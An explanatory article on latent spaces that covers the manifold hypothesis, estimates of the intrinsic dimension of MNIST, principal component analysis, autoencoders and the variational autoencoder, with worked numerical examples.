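# Latent spaces: low-dimensional representations of data and their use in interpreting AI models

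## What is a latent space, and why can a few numbers describe an image?

A latent space is a set of coordinates, usually few, that a model uses to describe data made up of many numbers. A photograph consists of millions of pixel values and a recording consists of a long series of amplitudes, and the model replaces either one with a shorter list of numbers. Engineers use latent spaces to compress data and to generate images and sound, and researchers use them to investigate what a trained model has learned.

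### Images as points

The usual teaching example is MNIST, a dataset researchers have used to test learning algorithms since 1998. It contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high. Each pixel's brightness is one number, so an image is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map and three specify a point in a room, these 784 numbers specify a point in a 784-dimensional space. Nobody can picture that space, but distance is calculated the same way as in two or three dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding pixels, so images are close together when those pixels have similar brightness.

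Almost none of this space contains images of digits. If each pixel can take 256 grey levels, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. An image picked at random would look like television static, because each pixel would be set without regard to its neighbours. In a real digit, the ink forms connected lines, and most pixels next to blank ones are blank too. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) states that images that look like noise fill pixel space almost entirely. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats an observation from a well-known textbook that every natural image has close neighbours that are also natural images, because one can slightly change its brightness or contrast. So real images take up a tiny part of pixel space, and one can move around within that part in small steps.

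The manifold hypothesis is that data with many coordinates lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions. A manifold is a smooth object, such as a curve or a surface, that can have any number of dimensions and looks flat from close up, much as the ground looks flat to someone standing on the Earth. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) illustrates the hypothesis with points on a cylinder. Each point has three coordinates in ordinary space, but a height and an angle are enough to locate it. The number of coordinates needed locally is the intrinsic dimension, which is 2 for the cylinder. The number of coordinates in the original data is the ambient dimension, which is 3 for the cylinder and 784 for MNIST.

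The usual explanation for such structure is that physical laws constrain the data. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives this explanation, with photographs of one object under changing light as an example. Handwriting is also constrained, because a pen has a roughly constant width and a hand moves smoothly, so most arrangements of ink never occur.

People use the word "manifold" loosely, as *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) both point out, and nothing guarantees that a given dataset forms a manifold in the mathematical sense. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) object to the idea of a single manifold. One can probably deform any handwritten 2 into any other 2 while keeping it a 2 throughout, but deforming a 2 into an 8 produces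 images along the way that are neither. They also see no reason why an 8 and a 1 should need the same number of coordinates. They propose a collection of separate pieces with different dimensions, roughly one per digit.

Brown and colleagues tested this with generators, networks that turn random numbers into images. A generator is a continuous function, so if its inputs form one connected region, its outputs do too, and they must include images in the gaps between digits. Brown and colleagues compared one generator trained on all of MNIST with a set of ten, one per digit, using the same total amount of computing. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the single generator scored 19.1 and the set of ten scored 13.5. Ten generators trained on random splits of the data scored 23.7, which rules out the extra parameters as the reason for the improvement. The "manifold"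 of MNIST images is therefore several pieces rather than one.

### A stroke that needs two numbers

Suppose someone draws nothing but straight strokes, all equally long and equally dark, all through the centre of the image. The drawings differ only in thickness and slant. Let *t* be the thickness in pixels and *θ* the angle by which the stroke leans from the vertical, and put the origin at the centre of the image. Within its length, the stroke covers the point (*x*, *y*) exactly when

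$$|x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta| \le t/2,$$

because the left side is the distance from that point to the middle line of the stroke. Given *t* and *θ*, this rule settles all 784 pixels. A scanner with ten times the resolution would record 78,400 pixels, and the rule would still need two numbers. The ambient dimension has grown a hundredfold and the intrinsic dimension is still 2.

In this example, thickness and slant are factors of variation, which are properties that differ between data items. The pair (*t*, *θ*) is a latent code, the list of numbers that gives a drawing's position in the latent space, and each entry of the code is a latent dimension. A decoder is the rule that turns a code into pixels, and an encoder computes a code from the pixels. Here the encoder could add up the ink and divide by the length of the stroke to get the thickness, then fit a line through the dark pixels to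 get the slant.

Dimensionality reduction means mapping data described by many numbers to fewer numbers while keeping chosen properties of the data. The encoder for the strokes keeps practically everything, since the decoder can redraw the picture. A short code for real digits usually loses something, so someone has to decide which losses are acceptable.

We can see what a latent dimension controls by changing it while keeping the others fixed, which is called a latent traversal. For example, we can keep the thickness at 3 pixels, increase the slant in steps from −30 to 30 degrees, and decode each code into an image. In the resulting row of images, the stroke tilts from left to right and its thickness stays the same.

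The strokes form a curved two-dimensional surface in pixel space. If one stroke leans 20 degrees to the left and another leans 20 degrees to the right, the average of their pixels is a faint X, which is not a stroke. The average of their codes has a slant of zero, and the decoder draws it as an upright stroke. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* notes that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is likewise not a natural image. A good latent space therefore not only describes images with fewer numbers but also lets a point between two codes represent an intermediate image.

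### How many numbers a digit needs

We have no rule like the one above for real handwriting, so we can only estimate the intrinsic dimension of MNIST. One way is to measure how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a surface, it quadruples the number, and in *d* dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵈ.

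Pope and colleagues used an estimator that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel built on this principle, in a version that David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani corrected. For each image *x* it finds the *k* nearest other images in the dataset and measures the distances *T*₁(*x*) to *T*ₖ(*x*), from the nearest to the *k*-th nearest. Over *n* images the estimate is

$$\hat d = 1/\bar L, \qquad \bar L = \text{average of } \log\bigl(T_k(x)/T_j(x)\bigr),$$

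where the average takes in all *n* images *x* and, for each image, its neighbours from *j* = 1 to *j* = *k* − 1.

A high-dimensional neighbourhood has much more room near its edge than near its middle, so most of the *k* neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. The ratios are then close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the estimate, which is the inverse of the average logarithm, is large. In a low-dimensional neighbourhood the distances are more spread out, so the estimate is small. The method assumes that the points are evenly dense within each small neighbourhood, which may or may not hold for images.

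The estimates for MNIST were 7, 11, 12 and 13 with *k* set to 3, 5, 10 and 20, respectively. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image, the estimates ranged from 26 to 43.

To check estimates like these, Pope and colleagues used images whose dimension has a known limit. They generated pictures of basenji dogs with BigGAN, an image generator that works from 128 input numbers, and fixed all but ten of the inputs at zero. These pictures cannot have more than ten dimensions, and the estimates settled around 10. With all 128 inputs free and 10,000 pictures, however, the estimates stayed between 20 and 32, so the method probably gives estimates that are too low when the true dimension is high. In another test, they started with printed characters and added scaling, shifting, rotation and shearing, one after another. With *k* = 3, the estimate was 1.8 for the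 plain characters and rose to 3.8, 5.1, 5.8 and 6.1. Each added kind of variation raised the estimate, as expected from the stroke example, though the last two added less than a full dimension each.

Other methods give different estimates of the dimension of MNIST. Three that Pope and colleagues tried gave 7, 15 and 25. For the digit 1 alone, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux list estimates from eight methods. Seven are between about 8 and 15, and the other is 85. They also list estimates from the same eight methods for photographs of a sculpted face, in which only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary. The accepted dimension there is 3, but the estimates range from 3.5 to 26.

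The number of dimensions is hard to estimate partly because the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood examined around each data point. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) gives estimates between 8 and 13 for the handwritten digit 1 as this size changes. In a very small neighbourhood, noise from the pen and the scanner looks like extra dimensions. A large one includes so much of the curved surface that it can no longer be treated as flat.

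A more direct approach is to train an encoder and a decoder and see how short the code can get. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites one study of MNIST that arrived at 9 numbers, another that arrived at 10 or fewer, and a third that reported accurate reconstructions from 5. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one digit at a time with codes of 13 to 31 numbers. Their estimator gives higher dimensions than rival methods. Codes of the length it predicted had clearly lower reconstruction error than those of the length one rival predicted, and longer codes brought no further improvement.

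These findings conflict less than they seem to, because whether five numbers are enough depends on how much of the image must be recovered. It seems safe to say that a digit needs around ten numbers, perhaps a few tens, but far fewer than 784. However, we can't tell from an estimate of 12 what the twelve properties are, or whether a person would have a name for any of them.

### Where the word comes from

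"Latent" comes from the Latin for "lying hidden." In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that a model infers from measured quantities because nobody measures it directly. The classic example is Charles Spearman's 1904 paper on general intelligence. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and Spearman proposed a single hidden factor to explain this. Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, looks for a small number of hidden variables that explain the correlations among many measured ones. Psychologists later used it to derive the "Big Five" personality traits. It reduces dimensions in the modern sense, since it can replace a person's answers to a long questionnaire with a few scores.

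The word implies less in machine learning than it did for Spearman, who meant his factor as a real trait of pupils. According to the blog post *Generative modelling in latent space*, the latent codes in today's image and sound generators hold perceptually meaningful information in compact form but do not stand for any known physical quantity. In many cases a network computes them from the input by a fixed function, so they are not even random variables. People who run a factor analysis commonly start by supposing that there is a hidden cause to find. That supposition does not come with a latent dimension in a trained network, so anyone interpreting the dimension has to test whether it corresponds to something a person would recognise.

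### Three things called latent spaces

The term now covers at least three different objects, and results about one of them do not automatically carry over to the others.

A model built to compress data has a narrow layer in the middle, called the bottleneck, and the decoder receives only what passes through it. In the networks of Ong and colleagues, layers of 256 and 128 units led to a bottleneck of 13 to 31 units, and the layers after it widened again. The latent space has few dimensions because the designer chose a small number of units for the bottleneck.

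An image generator such as BigGAN has a latent space at its input. It turns 128 random numbers into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which is 49,152 values. It is a decoder without an encoder, so it can produce a picture from any code but has no built-in way to find the code for an existing photograph.

Many current image generators combine a bottleneck with a generative model. *Generative modelling in latent space* describes how engineers first train an encoder and a decoder on images, then train a second model to generate codes, which the decoder turns into pixels. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators, works this way. These codes are shorter than the image but still long. They usually form a grid of vectors, and in VQGAN, an influential design, the grid has 256 times fewer positions than the image has pixels. Engineers chose this arrangement to save computation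 on detail that people do not perceive, not to make the coordinates interpretable.

Researchers also use the term "latent space" for networks that were not built to compress or generate data. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs into categories computes a list of numbers, called activations, in each hidden layer. The space of these lists is often not low-dimensional, and a hidden layer can have more units than the image has pixels. The intrinsic dimension of the activations is not always small either. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) had to extend their estimator to candidate dimensions as high as 400 to handle trained image networks.

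The exact figures are doubtful because two versions of the estimator disagreed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the layers where the estimates peaked. Huang and colleagues also cite a proof by Schulte and Rügamer that a network cannot raise the dimension of its data if its outputs change at a bounded rate with its inputs. Estimates based on nearest neighbours can still rise when the network stretches the distances between points. Even so, the activations of a hidden layer, including those in large language models, are not guaranteed to be described by a few numbers.

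Many researchers hope that latent spaces can help people understand a model as well as reduce the computation needed to run it. If a model represents each image with a few numbers, and a person can interpret those numbers as properties such as thickness and slant, that person could use them to see what the model has learned.

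## How does principal component analysis produce a latent space?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one of the oldest ways to make a latent space. Karl Pearson described it in 1901, and several research communities later rediscovered it under other names (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, *Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Until electronic computers arrived decades after Pearson's paper, it was practical only for very small datasets (Jolliffe and Cadima, *Principal component analysis*, 2016). Its encoder and decoder use only addition and multiplication, so we can follow exactly how each latent dimension arises.

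### From pixels to a code

Suppose we have *n* images with *p* pixels each, and write each image as a list *x* of *p* brightness values. We first average the images pixel by pixel to get the mean image *μ*, then subtract *μ* from every image to get the centred images. A positive number in a centred image means that the pixel is brighter than its average across the *n* images.

Next we form the covariance matrix, a table with *p* rows and *p* columns:

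$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top.$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each pixel, which measures how much that pixel's brightness differs from image to image. Every other entry is the covariance of two pixels, which is positive if they tend to be bright in the same images and negative if one tends to be bright when the other is dark.

We then look for the eigenvectors of *S*. These are the directions *v* that *S* stretches or shrinks without turning, so that *Sv* = *λv* for some number *λ*, the eigenvalue. A covariance matrix has *p* eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. We keep the *k* with the largest eigenvalues and make them the columns of a matrix *V*. The encoder and the decoder are

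$$z = V^\top(x-\mu), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + Vz.$$

The encoder projects the centred image onto the *k* directions. Each number in the code *z* is a weighted sum of the centred pixels, where the weights are the entries of one eigenvector. The decoder multiplies each eigenvector by its number in the code and adds the results to the mean image. Bandeira and colleagues call the eigenvectors the principal components, while Jolliffe and Cadima prefer to use that name for the numbers in the code.

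Principal component analysis looks for the directions along which the images vary most. The variance along a direction *v* of length 1 is *v*ᵀ*Sv*, where *S* is the covariance matrix. Maximising this while holding the length at 1 gives the condition *Sv* = *λv*, so the best direction must be an eigenvector of *S*. The variance along it is *v*ᵀ*Sv* = *λv*ᵀ*v* = *λ*, so we choose the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Searching again among the directions at right angles to the first gives the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on.

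The same directions also give the best reconstructions. A centred image splits into a part that the *k* components can rebuild and a remainder at right angles to it, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 = \lVert V^\top(x-\mu)\rVert^2 + \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2.$$

The left side does not depend on which directions we choose, so any increase in the first term on the right, the variation we keep, reduces the second term, the squared error, by the same amount. Bandeira and colleagues use this argument to prove that keeping the most variance and minimizing the total squared error are the same problem. No other projection onto a flat *k*-dimensional space has a smaller total squared error than the PCA projection. That total, divided by *n* − 1, equals the sum of the eigenvalues we left out.

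Adding another component leaves the earlier ones unchanged, and the numbers in the code are uncorrelated. The sign of a component is arbitrary, because −*v* satisfies the same equation as *v*. A high number in the code may therefore mean a thick stroke in one program and a thin stroke in another.

### An example with two pixels

Consider images with only two pixels, where a higher number means more ink, and suppose the covariance matrix is

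$$S = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each pixel has variance 5, and their covariance of 4 means that the two usually have a lot of ink or little ink together. Multiplying *S* by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). So (1, 1) and (1, −1) are eigenvectors of *S*, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, and we divide both by √2 to give them length 1. The eigenvalues are the variances along the two components and add up to 10, so the first component keeps 90% of the total variance.

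An image whose two pixels are 3 and 1 above average becomes (3, 1) after centring. Its code is (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83. The decoder multiplies the code by (1, 1)/√2 and gets (2, 2). Each pixel is off by 1, so the total squared error is 2.

PCA is optimal for the dataset as a whole, but a cruder method may do better on a given image. For example, storing only the first pixel of this image rebuilds it as (3, 0), with a squared error of 1, which is lower than PCA's error. Across the whole dataset, though, storing only the first pixel gives an average squared error of 5, while keeping the first component gives an average of 1.

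The first component adds the two pixels and the second subtracts one from the other, so we can read them as total ink and contrast. Our image has a contrast of (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41. If we keep this number too, the decoder adds (1, −1) to (2, 2) and recovers (3, 1) exactly.

Jolliffe and Cadima found a similar pair of components in real data, nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and represents overall size, because all nine weights have the same sign. The second accounts for 16.7% and represents an aspect of shape, because it contrasts a tooth's length with its height and width. In both examples, PCA produced the weights, and people named the components by interpreting them.

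### Components of handwritten digits

For MNIST, *S* has 784 rows and 784 columns. A component's share of the variance, often called its explained variance, is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all 784 eigenvalues. The code in *Chapter 8*, a textbook notebook on dimensionality reduction, applies PCA to the 60,000 MNIST training images and finds that 154 components keep 95% of the variance. Points scattered at random through 1,000 dimensions would need roughly 950 components to keep the same share, according to the notebook. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) estimates from a graph that about 100 components keep 90% of the variance in MNIST. Gupta (2026), in *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits*, used 5,000 of the images, 500 per digit, and found that 10 components keep about 50% of the variance and 50 keep over 80%.

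These percentages do not directly measure whether a person could read the rebuilt digit. Gupta rebuilt a few examples with different numbers of components. With two components, a 5 looked like something between an 8 and a 3, and a 7 looked like a 9. He judged that images rebuilt with 50 or more components kept nearly all their visual information.

There is no agreed rule for choosing *k*, the length of the PCA code, so the decision is largely the user's. A common approach is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and stop at the "elbow," where the curve flattens. Gupta saw a clear elbow in his data and examined seven components. Bandeira and colleagues found the elbow for MNIST poorly defined, though the notebook marks one at about 65 components. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common but subjective cut-off.

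A falling curve also does not prove that the data have few dimensions, because noise can produce one too. Bandeira and colleagues drew 1,000 points of noise in 500 dimensions, with a true variance of 1 in every direction. The theory they cite predicts that the sample's eigenvalues will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. One safeguard is to shuffle each pixel's values among the images and compare the eigenvalues before and after. Shuffling destroys the relations between pixels but preserves each pixel's variance.

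Each component has 784 weights, one per pixel, so we can display it as a 28 × 28 image, sometimes called an eigen-digit. Gupta coloured positive weights red and negative weights blue. He read the first eigen-digit as overall stroke thickness, the second as slant and curvature, and the third as diagonal structure. In the next four he saw top-bottom or left-right symmetry, loops, and a centre that is blank in a 0 and inked in a 1.

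A dataset with only one kind of digit gives different components. *Principal Component Analysis* (Liao, 2019) reproduces an example from the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which uses 658 handwritten 3s at 16 × 16 pixels. The textbook lays a grid over the first two components and compares the real 3s nearest to the grid points. The lower tail of the 3 gets longer along the first component, and the strokes get thicker along the second. This is better evidence than the look of an eigen-digit, because it shows how actual images change as a component's value changes. For these 3s, 12 components keep 63% of the variance and about 50 keep 90%.

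### Large variance and human concepts

PCA measures only how much pixels vary, not how much that variation matters to people. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) writes that the method assumes large variance means important structure, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect.

*Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* (2025) notes that the directions with the most variance need not be the ones that separate the classes. Suppose the images in the two-pixel example belong to two categories, depending on which pixel has more ink. The centred images (3, 1) and (1, 3) then belong to different categories, but both have the code 2.83 and the decoder rebuilds both as (2, 2). The one-number code keeps 90% of the variance but loses the category entirely. In the real data on fossil teeth, the teeth fall into two groups, which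 probably come from different animals and differ mainly along the shape component, with its 16.7% of the variance. On MNIST, Gupta found that 4s, 7s and 9s were practically indistinguishable by their first two numbers.

A component can also match a concept only partly. Gupta called the first MNIST component "thickness", but his plot shows that 1s mostly have very low values on it and 0s have the highest. He explains that a 1 sits in the middle of the image and puts little ink in the outer region, where the component varies most. So the component's value depends on which digit someone wrote as well as on stroke thickness. Gupta named the component by eye and did not measure stroke thickness, so we do not know how closely the component tracks it.

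The components also depend on the units. If we record the first of our two pixels on a scale ten times finer, its variance becomes 500 and the covariance becomes 40. The first component is then almost entirely the first pixel, with a weight about twelve times that of the second, so we can no longer interpret it as total ink. To avoid this, people often rescale every variable to the same variance before applying PCA. *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* rescales every MNIST pixel this way. Gupta did not, because most pixels are blank most of the time and rescaling would magnify noise in the background. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different components from the same images.

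Another obstacle is that components must be at right angles to each other. The pixel changes from a thicker pen may not be at right angles to those from a steeper slant, in which case at least one component has to mix the two. When there are many pixels, most components also give noticeable weights to a large number of them, which Jolliffe and Cadima describe as a common reason why components are hard to interpret.

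Statisticians can simplify components by forcing many of the weights to be exactly zero. In an analysis of air pressure over the Northern Hemisphere that Jolliffe and Cadima describe, this gave a first component that reflected only the pressure difference between north and south in the Atlantic, but the first component's share of the variance dropped from 21% to 17%. Statisticians can also rotate the kept components together within the space they span. This preserves their combined variance and can make each one easier to name, but the user must choose among many criteria for a good rotation.

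### Why a turning stroke needs many components

PCA describes data with straight lines and flat surfaces, but the images of a turning stroke lie on a curve. Shlens gives the example of a person riding a Ferris wheel, whose position depends only on the wheel's angle *θ*. If the wheel has radius 1, the rider's horizontal position is cos *θ* and the vertical position is sin *θ*. Over a full turn at constant speed, both have variance ½ and their covariance is zero. The two eigenvalues are therefore equal, so the variance is the same in every direction and one component keeps only half of the total. If we keep only the horizontal position, a rider near the top and a rider directly below, near the bottom, get the same code.

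For points spread evenly around a circle, the horizontal and vertical positions are uncorrelated but still closely related, since cos² *θ* + sin² *θ* = 1. Shlens explains that PCA removes only correlations and so misses such relations. PCA still gives the smallest squared error of any flat projection, but no flat projection to one dimension describes a circle well. We could switch to angle and radius before applying PCA, but only if we already knew that the data formed a circle.

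Strokes are harder for PCA than the wheel. Suppose a long, thin stroke is drawn at ten different slants. If we ignore the centre of the image, where all the strokes cross, and assume that no two strokes share a pixel and all have the same amount of ink, the ten images are equally far apart in pixel space. Ten equally distant points span nine dimensions, with the same variance in each. PCA therefore needs nine components to describe drawings that differ only in slant, and each component keeps a ninth of the variance. Real strokes at neighbouring slants overlap, so the first few components keep more than that, but the slant still does not fit into one of them.

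Under the decoder's formula, changing one number in the code makes each pixel brighter or darker at its own constant rate. A single component therefore cannot reproduce a stroke turning past a pixel, which takes the pixel from blank to dark and back to blank. It can imitate a small change of slant, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight, and this may be why some eigen-digits look like slant. Over a larger range, a latent traversal fades ink out in one place and in at another without moving the stroke.

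For the same reason, the point halfway between two PCA codes decodes to the pixel-by-pixel average of the two reconstructions. If one stroke leans left and the other leans right, this average is again the faint X.

PCA projects data onto a flat subspace, even when the data is curved. The notebook *Chapter 8* compares curved data to a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. A flat projection squashes the roll's layers together instead of unrolling them. This probably explains part of why PCA needs 154 components to keep 95% of the variance in MNIST, although Pope and colleagues estimated the dataset's intrinsic dimension at roughly 7 to 13. The comparison is rough, since 95% is an arbitrary threshold and some of the variance is noise.

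Gupta also tried UMAP, a method that arranges images on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. It separated several digits better than PCA did, but gave him no way to rebuild images from their positions on the map. One can get both a curved encoder and a curved decoder by training a neural network called an autoencoder.

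## How do autoencoders learn a latent space?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The input has to pass through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer units than the input, so the network cannot just copy it. The layers before the bottleneck form the encoder, and the layers after it form the decoder. The bottleneck holds the latent code. For MNIST images, the input and output each have 784 units, and the bottleneck might have 30.

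Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually applies a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. For example, the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) maps any number *a* to a value between 0 and 1, and the rectifier max(0, *a*) turns negative numbers into zero.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network encodes and decodes a batch of *n* images, and the training program measures the average squared error,

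$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - D(E(x_i))\rVert^2,$$

where *E* is the encoder and *D* is the decoder. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how *L* would change with each weight, which is known as backpropagation, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers *L*. It repeats this for many batches. Nobody labels the images or decides what the latent dimensions should mean.

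### The linear case

Suppose we leave out the curved functions and centre the images. The encoder then multiplies an image *x* by a matrix *A*, and the decoder multiplies the code by a matrix *B*. If the code has *k* numbers, every reconstruction *BAx* lies in the same flat *k*-dimensional space. PCA already finds the flat space with the smallest total squared error, so a linear autoencoder can at best match it. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PCAE*, cite a 1989 result by Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik, according to which the error is smallest exactly when

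$$A = QV^\top, \qquad B = VQ^{-1},$$

where the columns of *V* are the first *k* PCA components and *Q* is any *k* × *k* matrix that has an inverse. The reconstruction is *VQ*⁻¹*QV*ᵀ*x* = *VV*ᵀ*x*, which is PCA's reconstruction whatever *Q* is.

The code, however, depends on *Q*. Suppose PCA gives an image the code (2, 1), where the first number is thickness and the second is slant. Another encoder could store their sum and difference, (3, 1). Its decoder would recover the thickness as (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the slant as (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Both autoencoders rebuild the image equally well, but neither number in the second code is thickness or slant. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, a linear autoencoder only has to find the right subspace, while PCA also picks particular axes within it.

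Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, trained a linear autoencoder with a 16-number code on MNIST. Its weights, displayed as images, looked entirely different from the first 16 principal components. The numbers in such a code are correlated and unordered, so one can't shorten the code by keeping the first eight, as with PCA, and must train a new network.

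Plaut then applied a standard matrix decomposition to the decoder's weights and recovered the components approximately, seven of them with the opposite sign. Plaut presents this method as a hypothesis because an earlier attempt at a proof contained an error. The method cannot work for every *Q* in the formula above, but it may have worked here because Plaut also penalised large weights, which according to Zhan and colleagues leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined.

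### What curved functions add

If the decoder has only one layer of weights and no nonlinear function at the output, the autoencoder's reconstructions lie in a flat space even if the encoder is nonlinear, because the decoder can only add up *k* fixed images in varying amounts. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) cites a 1988 paper by Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp for the result that a two-layer network cannot beat PCA on squared error, even with nonlinear units.

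With a layer of rectifiers between the code and the output, a single latent number can turn a stroke. Consider a pixel that the stroke should cover when its slant *θ* is close to 20 degrees. Three rectifiers can give this pixel the brightness

$$\max(0,\theta-10) - 2\max(0,\theta-20) + \max(0,\theta-30).$$

The pixel's value is 0 up to a slant *θ* of 10 degrees, rises to 10 at 20 degrees, then falls to 0 at 30 degrees and stays there. Other pixels can rise and fall in the same way at other slants. As *θ* increases, pixels darken and fade one after another and the stroke turns, which a single PCA component cannot reproduce.

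### A deep autoencoder from 2006

Researchers had known since the 1980s that backpropagation could in principle train autoencoders with many layers, but this was hard in practice. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, explained that large starting weights typically led to poor solutions, while with small ones the error hardly responded to changes in the early layers. They therefore first trained the layers one at a time, each as part of a small network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, to model the patterns in the layer below. They then added a mirror image of these layers as the decoder and trained the whole network to reduce the reconstruction error.

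Their first test used artificial 28 × 28 images of curves. Three points in the plane determined each curve, so six numbers were enough to describe it. The encoder's layers had 784, 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units. With pretraining, the network rebuilt new curves almost perfectly from six numbers. Without it, the network produced the average training image for every input, even after long training. A shallower network, with one layer of 532 units between the input and the code, could learn without pretraining, but more slowly than with it.

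For MNIST, the encoder had layers of 784, 1000, 500, 250 and 30 units, and the decoder had the same layers in reverse. The first hidden layer was larger than the image, but Hinton and Salakhutdinov later found that 500 units there worked about as well as 1000. They compared the autoencoder with PCA and with "logistic PCA," which has a linear encoder and a one-layer decoder with the logistic function at its outputs. These are the average squared errors per image on test data:

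| Images | Numbers in the code | Deep autoencoder | Logistic PCA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 6 | 1.44 | 7.64 | – |
| Curves | 18 | – | 2.45 | 5.90 |
| MNIST digits | 30 | 3.00 | 8.01 | 13.87 |
| Face patches | 30 | 126 | – | 135 |

The MNIST pixels ranged from 0 to 1, so an error of 3.00 over 784 pixels means that a typical pixel was off by about 0.06, compared with 0.13 for PCA. Logistic PCA, which has no deep layers, accounts for 5.86 of the 10.87 points by which the autoencoder beat PCA, so the deep layers explain only part of the improvement. The face patches used a different brightness scale, so their errors are not comparable with the others, but the autoencoder's advantage there was only about 7%. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argued that squared error understates the improvement on faces because it does not fully reflect the fine detail that people notice.

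### Gaps and arbitrary axes

The error *L* depends only on how well the decoder reconstructs the training images from their codes. An autoencoder with a one-number code could place all the 1s near 5 and all the 7s near 500, and *L* would be no higher than if the two groups were neighbours. Training does not determine what the decoder produces from a code of 250. A latent traversal can therefore pass through codes that the decoder was never trained on, and someone who wants to generate new digits does not know which codes to choose.

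The axes of the latent space are also arbitrary. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) derives the free choice of *Q* in the linear case, and *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) reports a counterpart in nonlinear networks. A nonlinear encoder can also bend and stretch the latent space, as long as the decoder can undo the change. An autoencoder that rebuilds digits well may therefore have no latent dimension that a person could name.

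### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, describe it as well known that good reconstruction alone does not produce a useful representation. Their variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each image as a distribution over codes instead of a single code. For every latent dimension, the encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The program then draws a random number *ε* from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

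$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

The decoder rebuilds the image from *z*. All the randomness is in *ε*, so *z* changes smoothly with *μ* and *σ*, and backpropagation can still adjust the encoder. In their experiments, Kingma and Welling drew one code per image and used batches of 100 images.

Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr] - D_{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

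Here *q*(*z*|*x*) is the encoder's distribution for the image *x*, and *p*(*z*) is the standard normal. The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, so it rewards good reconstructions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*/*p*) over codes drawn from *q*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it penalises the encoder for departing from the standard normal. Kingma and Welling show that this objective is never greater than log *p*(*x*), the log-probability of the image under the whole model. Researchers therefore call the objective the evidence lower bound.

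For normal distributions, we can work out the penalty exactly. In one dimension, the average of log *q* is −½ ln(2π*σ*²) − ½, and the average of log *p* is −½ ln(2π) − ½(*μ*² + *σ*²). Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\right),$$

and the total penalty is the sum over all latent dimensions.

Suppose the encoder gives an image *μ* = 1 and *σ* = 0.5 in some dimension. The penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The mean's distance from zero contributes 0.5 nats, and the distribution being narrower than the standard normal contributes 0.32. With *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, the penalty is ½(0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0.

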